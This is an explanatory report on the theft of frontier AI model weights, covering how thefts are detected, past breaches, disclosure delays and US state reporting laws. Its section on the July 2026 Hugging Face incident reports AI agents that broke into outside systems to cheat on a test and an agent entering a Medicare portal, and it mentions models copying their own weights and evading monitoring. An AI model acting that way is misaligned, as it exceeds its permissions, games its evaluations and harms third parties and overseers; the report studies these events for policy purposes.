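# Whether to disclose the theft of a frontier AI model

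## What would disclosing a stolen AI model involve?

A frontier AI model is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips to adjust a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer or government that learns that someone has stolen a copy has to decide whom to tell, what to say and when.

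### What the thief has

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, notes that a developer keeps a model's weights in what amounts to one computer file. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes researchers at the think tank RAND as saying that in some cases, though not all, the weights would let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of what training cost. *Certified Safe* slightly overstates this by treating possession of the file as equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief still needs the chips to run it. The file also reveals the model's architecture but not much about the methods behind it, as Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick survey of thieves' motives. Someone with only the weights therefore has one finished model but little information about how to build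 the next, though Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the trade secrets too.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer has no missing file to notice. The developer also cannot undo the copy, whereas it can revoke a leaked password or access key. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suspected that an intruder had reached secret credentials on one of its platforms, and it revoked the access tokens among them, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. A revoked token no longer works, but a developer has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. The holder can duplicate them, move them abroad or sell them, and the developer cannot count the copies.

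The copy also runs without most of the protections that surround the original. A commercial developer keeps some safeguards on its own servers, where filters screen what users type and what the model answers, and monitoring lets staff spot misuse and close accounts. The stolen file includes none of these. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo this with further training. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), safety training leaves the dangerous capabilities in place and makes the model very rarely use them, and anyone with the weights can unlock them cheaply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, agree that stolen weights run without the developer's mitigations and that the holder can remove safeguards. They add that the thief has less to unlock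 if the developer filtered harmful material out of the training data, although filtering at that scale is difficult and error-prone.

How much a theft matters depends heavily on which model was stolen. Leading models spend months inside the company before release, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that these internal models are the most worth stealing, since a rival who steals a model only after its release remains a follower. Banerjee largely agrees, and doubts that a released model's weights are worth much if open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are only a couple of months behind. That gap, the open-weight lag, roughly limits how long a thief has something that the rest of the world can't get. Disclosure is more complicated for the developer if the model is unreleased, because the public may not know that it exists and announcing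 the theft would reveal it.

### How a developer finds out

A developer that detects a possible theft is more likely to have a clue than a clear answer. The clue usually leaves some doubt about whether the copy is complete, which model it is (developers save many versions during training) and who has it.

The first clue to a theft might be a large transfer to an address that nobody recognises. Logs may show how much data left and where it went, but not what it was. A transfer that broke off halfway might leave the thief with a useless fragment, while several small ones might add up to the whole file. Working out what was taken takes time. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed access to some internal datasets and credentials while staff were still assessing whether the intruder had touched partner or customer data. First assessments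 can also be wrong. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes how Notion learned about the October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Notion heard on 2 November that the intruders had probably reached only synthetic test data, and on 6 November that they might have taken real records too.

The clue may also come from a person, when an insider confesses or colleagues catch one. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors later charged one of its engineers with planting it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That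 is probably as much as any company could honestly claim two weeks into an investigation, but it is much weaker than saying he took nothing. Theft by insiders is hard to detect because their access is legitimate, so it may look like ordinary work in the logs. A confession helps, but the person confessing has reasons to understate what they took and who they gave it to.

Third, the developer might learn of the theft from an outside tip. An intelligence service might discover that a foreign group has the weights of a company's model but be unable to explain how it knows, so the developer couldn't check the claim. Tips also may not reach the people who can act on them. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed credentials, warned an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI on 2 March 2025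 that a private access key was visible online. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly.

Finally, the stolen model may turn up elsewhere. If a thief published it or sold access to it, Banerjee thinks the original developer could easily identify it, for instance by typing a secret phrase that triggers a hidden response trained into the model before the theft. This works only if outsiders can query the model, so it would not help if a state ran its copy inside its own data centre. Bengio and colleagues also caution that some modifications to a model defeat the techniques for identifying it.

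Resemblance between models can also wrongly suggest theft. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI's chatbot, Kimi, had been secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Anthropic's model Claude and presenting the replies as its own (*В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI*, in the Russian security magazine Xakep, 2026). If the allegation is right, someone testing Kimi in that period could have recognized Claude's replies and wrongly concluded that Moonshot had stolen Claude's weights.

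### That it happened, how, and who did it

A developer can reveal that a theft took place, how the thief did it, and who the thief was (attribution). These facts can be released separately and by different parties.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a clear example, although it wasn't a theft of a frontier model. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. OpenAI later attributed it to its own models, which it said had been looking for material to cheat on a test and had used a combination of stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The case also adds AI models to the list of suspects. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* counts a model copying its own weights to an outside server among the ways weights could leave a company, and a developer disclosing such an incident would be attributing it to its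 own product.

The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint in the recording-device case described the method and named the suspect but did not name the company. OpenAI then identified itself. So a disclosure can make the method and the suspect's name public while withholding even the victim's identity.

A developer can be certain about one element and not the others. It might conclude from network logs that someone took a complete copy of the model, but have no idea who has it. Or it might be confident from an intelligence tip about who has a stolen model, but have only a vague idea of which model it is and how they got it.

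### Who might hear, and who might speak first

A notice given in confidence to an authority, a partner or a customer is a report. A statement that anyone can read is public disclosure. Between complete silence and public disclosure there are several audiences, from narrowest to widest:

1. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies. OpenAI took the recording device to the FBI and announced it only after the arrest.
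2. Regulators, whom some laws now oblige developers to notify of certain incidents.
3. Cloud partners and rival laboratories, which may face the same intruder. OpenAI passed on its findings about Moonshot, described below, through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.
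4. Customers. In 2024 Hugging Face emailed the affected users before it published anything, and it also told law enforcement and data protection authorities.
5. The public, which includes investors, foreign governments and the thief.

Policy proposals mostly concern the upper part of this list. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches three regimes for making AI developers adopt security standards, and each requires developers to report incidents. The summaries of two regimes include public disclosure, but as a penalty for companies that break the rules. Legislators are harder to place, because they can receive secrets and also make information public. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of 20 November on Chinese AI models (2026) recommends sharing more threat information but has a classified annex.

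The developer doesn't always get to choose whether a theft becomes public. A government can bring charges or publish its own findings. A partner that has to notify people may reveal enough for others to work out the rest. When Uber told its drivers in autumn 2026 that a supplier's breach had exposed their data, it didn't name the supplier, but reporters did, as TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* describes. In the xAI case, a security consultant posted about the exposed key on LinkedIn, and a journalist published the story after xAI didn't answer the journalist's request for comment. An employee who thinks the company is hiding something can go to a reporter or a regulator.

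The thief could also reveal the theft. Banerjee can imagine activists releasing a stolen model on principle, but thinks a state is unlikely to, because it would suffer diplomatically if the world knew it had robbed an American company. A developer that stays silent is therefore relying on a fair number of people it doesn't control to keep the secret, though the thief may be the least likely of them to reveal it.

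### What has happened so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weaker evidence about how often thieves succeed than it may seem, because the public record would not include thefts that nobody noticed or that a company or intelligence service kept secret.

It also leaves out two things that people often describe as stealing a model. One is a leak, in which someone with legitimate access exposes it, usually by accident. The key that the xAI employee left online could have let strangers query at least 60 private models, and AI Frontiers describes a second slip in July 2025, when a staffer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Both leaks opened a door to models on xAI's own machines, a door that xAI could close. Neither handed anyone the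 weights. (A leak can of course involve the weights themselves, and then it is as irreversible as a theft.)

The other is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller doesn't need to break in anywhere and never sees the original's weights. The result is a different model with some of the original's abilities. OpenAI described a large campaign of this kind in autumn 2026. It began on 1 July with a few requests written to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, Xakep reports, the company logged more than 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users. Investigators later found similar activity from the accounts of 15,000 users, and OpenAI shut the campaign down on 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot AI and said it couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged together.

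A distilled model, like a stolen one, may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but distillation is much easier to disclose. The requests pass through the developer's own service, so staff can count them, block the accounts, fix the flaw and announce all of this at once. I'd guess this is part of why companies talk about it so freely.

The finding still seems to hold for frontier models at the end of 2026, though this is slightly less clear-cut. At the end of September, Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report, that few, rather than no, cases of stolen weights are known. The report also describes letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors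 to access their weights. A month later, the blogger thezvi judged in *AI #192* that friendly testers had carried out most of the year's important hacks, including one that got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages.

The breaches at Fireworks are the closest thing to a counterexample to the strict claim that no theft of model weights is on public record. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data that the company said intruders had reached. TechRadar quotes the company's wording as "incomplete models", for a limited set of accounts, and *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks mainly gives its customers access to open models, and none of these reports points to a frontier developer's weights. If a customer did lose a complete model of its own, the claim would already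 be out of date.

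## When have AI companies made a breach public, and when have they not?

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed, so evidence about how developers behave has to come from related incidents. In some, intruders reached a company's other secrets. In others, the weights leaked or a company's own model carried out the break-in. For each incident, it helps to know what the intruder got, when the company knew, whom it told, who made the incident public and why, and what followed.

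### OpenAI in 2023 and in 2026

The closest parallel to a theft of weights happened at OpenAI in early 2023. An intruder got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their newest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the intrusion on 4 July 2024.

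The newspaper's sources gave two reasons for the silence. The intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason is sensible for an ordinary data breach but suits an AI developer badly, because the company could give the same reason if a thief had copied only a model's weights. The second reason depended on OpenAI's own guess, and the company hadn't gone to the FBI, which might have been able to check it.

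After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He called the dismissal political, and OpenAI said that his security concerns hadn't led to it. Other employees had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. One complaint was that anyone who could read the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects.

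OpenAI handled the recording device of 2026 very differently. It went to the FBI, and the public learned of the device on 13 October, less than two weeks after its discovery, when the Justice Department announced an arrest. An OpenAI spokeswoman told reporters that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". That claim is much easier to make when a suspect is in custody than when an unidentified intruder has got away with the company's research discussions. The faster disclosure may reflect a change of policy, or only that this news reflected better on the company. Prosecutors also had a say in when the news came out, because OpenAI had gone to the FBI.

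### Intruders who meant no harm

Several companies have learned of a weakness from researchers who broke in as a test. The company usually hears first and the public later, though the company and the researchers may not agree on the terms of disclosure.

In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, broke into three services that host AI models for other businesses: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes one of them, Hillai Ben-Sasson, as saying they had reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code". Wiz reported the flaws to each company, the companies addressed them, and Wiz published its findings. Ben-Sasson praised all three companies for how they responded. The public knows that outsiders reached private models in these cases because the outsiders wanted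 to publish.

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, used AI agents to find flaws in business software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. In under 12 hours, it reached salary data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says nobody reached customers' conversations with Claude, its code or its weights. The company cut off the access the same day and told federal officials, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). The public learned of the breach on 26 October from the Washington Post, which had obtained Cathedral's report.

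Inc. Russia adds that Cathedral submitted its findings in early October, through a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and also told the makers of the software. Anthropic took the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. The need for those fixes would be a reasonable ground for waiting, since an earlier announcement could have led other attackers to target software that many companies use. But by late October the report was already circulating among federal agencies, and an unnamed senior Trump administration official was voicing alarm about it.

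Anthropic said that its monitoring had noticed the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and broken the programme's rules by not revealing everything it did. Cathedral said that it had kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security services to the US government, so it gains from a frightening report, while Anthropic gains from a reassuring one. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought that they were serious and that Anthropic could have done much better. An independent assessment like his is valuable, and most of the other cases don't have one.

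Outsiders have also found gaps that companies had overlooked. KrebsOnSecurity reports that when GitGuardian finally reached xAI's security team about the exposed key, the team told it to file a report through a bug bounty programme. The repository containing the key disappeared a few hours later. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview without permission, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. No one claimed to have the weights in either case.

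The Chinese developer MiniMax had a similar but more awkward experience in November 2026. Between July and November, Dragos, an American security firm, sent AI services nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and watched for anyone opening the links. It published the results on 19 November without naming the company it suspected. *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, in The Standard, reports that Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, later named MiniMax to Reuters. MiniMax replied that its security system had stored links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats, and that this had stopped. That could account for many of the visits, but it's harder to see how it explains one link that turned up weeks later in a workplace chat channel, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

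MiniMax described what happened as a security feature, not a breach, so by its account it had nothing to disclose. A developer could make the same mistake about an unusual transfer of weights, or use the same excuse.

### Weights that leaked in public

Two developers have lost control of model weights, and neither had much choice about whether to disclose it. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a full copy. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process and that it would keep sharing the models with researchers. It also asked websites to take copies down. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask how it had weighed the risks of the release.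 In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Within a few days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked miqu, which he described as a compressed version of an old model. Mistral didn't demand its removal, and Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting the company.

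Both companies could be relaxed about the leaks because Meta had already given LLaMA to many researchers and Mensch could say that his model was out of date. Neither leak exposed a developer's best unreleased system, so they are probably weak evidence of how a company would react to losing one. In both cases the person with the weights wanted others to have them, so the public knew almost as soon as the company did. If a thief wanted the model for private use, the company would have much more time to decide whether to disclose the theft.

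### An attack on other people

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed an attack campaign, though the attackers stole nothing from the company. In mid-September it had noticed that a group it called GTG-1002 was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers aimed at about thirty targets around the world and succeeded in a small number of cases. In the ten days after it noticed the activity, Anthropic closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

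Anthropic said it disclosed the case so that companies, governments and researchers could strengthen their defences. Some security researchers objected that the account had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help others recognise the same intruder and that a defender would want most. Anthropic still set a useful example for disclosing a theft by telling the authorities and the victims during the investigation and the public afterwards.

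But this was easier to announce than a theft would be. Anthropic came across as the company that caught the spies, although they had used its product. A developer that had lost its weights to the same group would have to explain how the spies got in.

### When the intruder is the company's own model

Hugging Face was the first to disclose its July 2026 breach, followed by the company whose models carried out the attack. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion. At that point it had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, and it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

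According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. It said so publicly the next day. OpenAI stressed that its own security team had found the unusual activity, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun to reconstruct it by the time the two companies were in contact. Hugging Face had also made the attack public before OpenAI knew it was the source. By then silence would have been a poor choice for OpenAI anyway, because Hugging Face was investigating and might have identified the source itself.

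CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* brought OpenAI's description of the event to a wide audience. According to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), two days after the company's statement the FBI was declining to comment and critics were calling for "more transparency".

More details came out in stages. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) said that it had been working with the security firm CrowdStrike since the early days of the response, and that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, were assessing the models' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face revealed around the same time that it had first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. Its staff then switched to an open model from the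 Chinese company Z.ai. The original notice hadn't named the model that refused.

By the end of July, OpenAI had also found that its models had reached more outside organisations and services than it first reported, including customer environments on other AI infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The full reports, published on 26 August, showed that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). METR counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 had joined the attack.

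The basic story was public within days of the attack, but it took six weeks to learn how far the agents had got. The July statements identified the right culprit but made the damage seem much smaller than it was.

OpenAI was slower in another case from the same summer. In June 2026 one of its agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, ten to forty days later. A parliamentary hearing followed. The difference in speed might be partly due to public pressure, though the two cases aren't a controlled comparison. Hugging Face had already gone public, which put pressure on whoever was responsible, while OpenAI faced no comparable pressure to report the Australian breach quickly.

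### Fireworks AI

The breaches at Fireworks have the best-documented timeline of these cases. Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials on 6 October 2026 and first notified the public three days later, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Fireworks said then that the intruder had reached secrets, such as access keys, that a limited number of customers had stored with it. The company had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

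On 24 October the intruder came back through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks detected this the same day but did not disclose it until 9 November, when it also corrected the first notice. It now said that the October intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). By then the company had notified law enforcement and hired investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks. It was also in talks with investors about a new funding round at roughly twice its July valuation, which gave it a reason to want the matter settled and seen as minor.

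*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) refers to "incomplete model weights", which could mean that the intruder copied only part of a finished model's file, or that the file came from a training run that hadn't ended. A fragment may be useless, but a model saved partway through training can often run. 杨 takes the second reading and describes the weights as unfinished. Accounts also differ on which breach was responsible. Claims Journal ties the models to the first breach, as does the wording of the Fireworks update quoted by TechRadar, while Inc. Russia lists weights among the losses from the second breach. The update is the better evidence because it is the company's own account.

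Fireworks hasn't said whose weights were stolen, except that they came from customers' accounts. Customers adapt the open models that Fireworks runs with their own data, so the intruder most likely took partly trained, customised versions of models whose originals anyone can download. The customers that have come forward describe other losses. Uber lost drivers' licence data, and Cursor, which makes coding software, lost records of its coding agent's work. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion lost chat transcripts from under 1% of its customers' workspaces, and that most of the transcripts can't be traced to a particular customer. Fireworks linked the first intrusion to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, so the weights may not have been the main target.

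The customers heard at different times. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, two days after someone used the compromised credentials to read Uber's data, and Uber filed public notices a month later. Notion heard only on 2 November. Cursor found that an attacker had used credentials from the exposed records to plant a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on 29 October. Cursor warned its customers the next day. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the problems at all three companies.

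### How long the public waited

In the table below, the delay runs from the day someone at the company first knew of the event to the day the public could read about it. The figures are approximate where a company gave only the week or month. The table omits cases with no clear discovery date, such as MiniMax's.

| Case | Company knew | Public knew | Days | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
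| Meta, LLaMA weights | early March 2023 | early March 2023 | about 0 | Anonymous poster |
| OpenAI, internal forum | April 2023 at the latest | 4 July 2024 | at least 431 | New York Times |
| Mistral, "miqu" weights | late January 2024 | late January 2024 | about 0 | Anonymous poster |
| Hugging Face, stored credentials | same week | 31 May 2024 | up to 5 | Hugging Face |
| xAI, exposed key | 2 March 2025 (one employee) | 1 May 2025 | about 60 | Security consultant and KrebsOnSecurity |
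| Anthropic, GTG-1002 | mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | about 60 | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, agent attack | same week | 16 July 2026 | up to 4 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, its role in that attack | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 1 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | August 2026 | Government told 10 September 2026 | 10 to 40 (to the government) | OpenAI reported it to the government |
| OpenAI, recording device | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 | US prosecutors |
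| Anthropic, Cathedral | early October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | about 20 | Washington Post |
| Fireworks, first breach | 6 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 3 (34 for the models) | Fireworks |
| Fireworks, second breach | 24 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 16 | Fireworks |

Companies that announced their own breaches generally did so quickly, apart from the GTG-1002 case. The breaches that the press revealed took longer to become public, partly because journalists can only reveal what a company hasn't yet announced. A bigger distortion is that the table leaves out any breach that is still secret. A table made in June 2024 would have omitted OpenAI's 2023 intrusion, and nobody can say how many other breaches are missing from this one.

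Whether customers were affected seems to explain how quickly companies disclosed a breach better than its seriousness does. Hugging Face in 2024 and Fireworks in 2026 both had customers who needed to replace exposed keys, and warning that many people is close to a public announcement. In 2023 OpenAI lost technical discussions but no customer information, and it told only its staff and board. A theft of weights alone would be more like OpenAI's case, since customers would have no password to change. If developers followed past practice, they would probably keep such a theft quiet. But that prediction relies heavily on the 2023 case. Some states have since passed laws requiring developers to report certain incidents, and in 2026 OpenAI itself went straight to the FBI over a much smaller loss.

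The cases better support a narrower claim, that first announcements tend to understate what happened. Fireworks first said it had no evidence that the intruder had touched customers' models, then admitted that some had been stolen. OpenAI's list of affected services grew within ten days. The first announcements were incomplete because investigators hadn't finished looking. A developer that announced a suspected theft in the first week would likely have to correct itself later, and might be reluctant to speak early for that reason.

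## Which authorities must be told, and does that make the theft public?

At the end of 2026, no law plainly requires an AI developer to tell the public that someone has copied its model's weights. Several laws require reports to an authority, but the reports are mostly confidential. Many of these laws cover a theft only if it has a further consequence, such as an injury or the loss of personal data. A company may therefore have more legal duties after losing a few thousand customers' driving licence numbers than after losing its best model.

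Crime victims in the United States have no general duty to report the crime to the police, so OpenAI probably broke no law by not telling the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its systems.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The duty applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only very large training runs exceed.

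The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same list:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
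- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Exfiltration means moving the weights out of the developer's systems, so it covers theft. Lawyers might argue about whether the condition on death or injury applies to all three acts in the clause on weights, but exfiltration is the act closest to that condition in the sentence. On any natural reading, a theft of the weights is reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

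A human's theft of a model doesn't in itself count as a catastrophic harm under the laws. They define catastrophic risk partly as a risk of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, and a frontier model may well be worth that much. But the damage has to come from an incident in which the model does something, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. The laws also exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

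The answer may be different if the model copied itself. A model that deceived its developer to send its own weights elsewhere could fall under the clause on deception even if no one was hurt, provided the incident also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. So the three states may require a report when a model sends out its own weights, but not when a foreign intelligence service steals them.

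A theft can become reportable later. If a thief copies the weights in March and someone uses the copy in October to make a poison that injures people, the theft has then resulted in injury. The developer would still have to find out that its model was involved, and it would have no logs to check if the copy ran on private computers. The laws also set a shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this doesn't make a quiet theft reportable, because the deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

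The condition may have been a late addition to the bill. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the bill, attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to late amendments. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers still has a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That could be a leftover from an earlier draft. The wider definition doesn't create a duty to report, but it affects which employees the law protects. An employee whose job covers the risk of such incidents can tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a theft, and the company can't lawfully punish them for it, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

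### What a state report contains and who can read it

The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines and recipients. In California a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. In New York it has 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting as soon as the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's law. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and developers there must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

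The report can be brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states let the developer amend it later, which matters because first accounts of a breach are often incomplete.

These reports aren't public, because all three states exempt them from their freedom of information laws. California's legislature explained that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials in California and Illinois may still send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and the copies remain exempt.

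The public will get only an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies train frontier models that a summary mentioning a single theft of weights would lead people to guess which company it was. But officials must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or national security, and they might well decide that this includes the theft.

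California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these provisions for ignoring it. For any developer above the threshold, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

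Large developers can also become liable indirectly, through the framework they must publish describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. They face the same fines if they don't follow it, so a developer that promises in its framework to notify the government of any theft is legally required to do so. Even without such a promise, a developer can't make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. After a theft, that would restrict what it could say about its security, but it could still say nothing.

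### Should a theft be reportable before anyone gets hurt?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable "even in the absence of harm". They work on AI law at the Institute for Law and AI, and they wrote the article after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that OpenAI might have had no duty to report the attack under any of the three state laws, even though its own models had carried it out.

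They argue that a report required only after mass injury or enormous damage gives officials little information they won't already have heard. They also argue that the present laws get the order wrong, because developers often can't judge whether an incident shows an increased risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation.

Both arguments seem even stronger for theft than for the case that prompted them. The danger of a stolen model depends heavily on who has it. The developer may have no way to find that out, but an intelligence agency might. Under the current definition, the agency might not hear from the developer until somebody had used the model to hurt people, when the agency could do much less to help.

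Arnold and Llerena also want the reports to include more information. They suggest letting agencies write detailed rules and investigate, so that officials could ask how the company detected an incident, how long that took and how quickly it alerted the people affected. They want the information to reach the federal government, since a state agency lacks the expertise and authority to deal with a threat to national security.

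One objection to requiring reports is their cost, which should be small for theft of weights because such thefts are rare, or at least rarely detected. A company that has just lost a frontier model will also spend far more on lawyers and investigators than on reporting the theft. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the cost down with a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. Mitch and colleagues rate a government-enforced security regime as the most burdensome of their options for industry, but that regime also includes audits, inspections and independent penetration tests, so the rating is weak evidence of what reporting alone would cost.

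A second objection is that officials would get too many reports to read. Companies warned that the broad definition in a federal rule on cyber incidents would "flood" the responsible agency with reports of minor events, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The same problem could arise here if legislators simply deleted the words about death and injury from the state definition. The clause would then cover any "unauthorized access" to the weights, including by an engineer who opened a folder without the right permission. A duty limited to copies that have left the developer's control, or that the developer reasonably believes have left it, would produce few reports.

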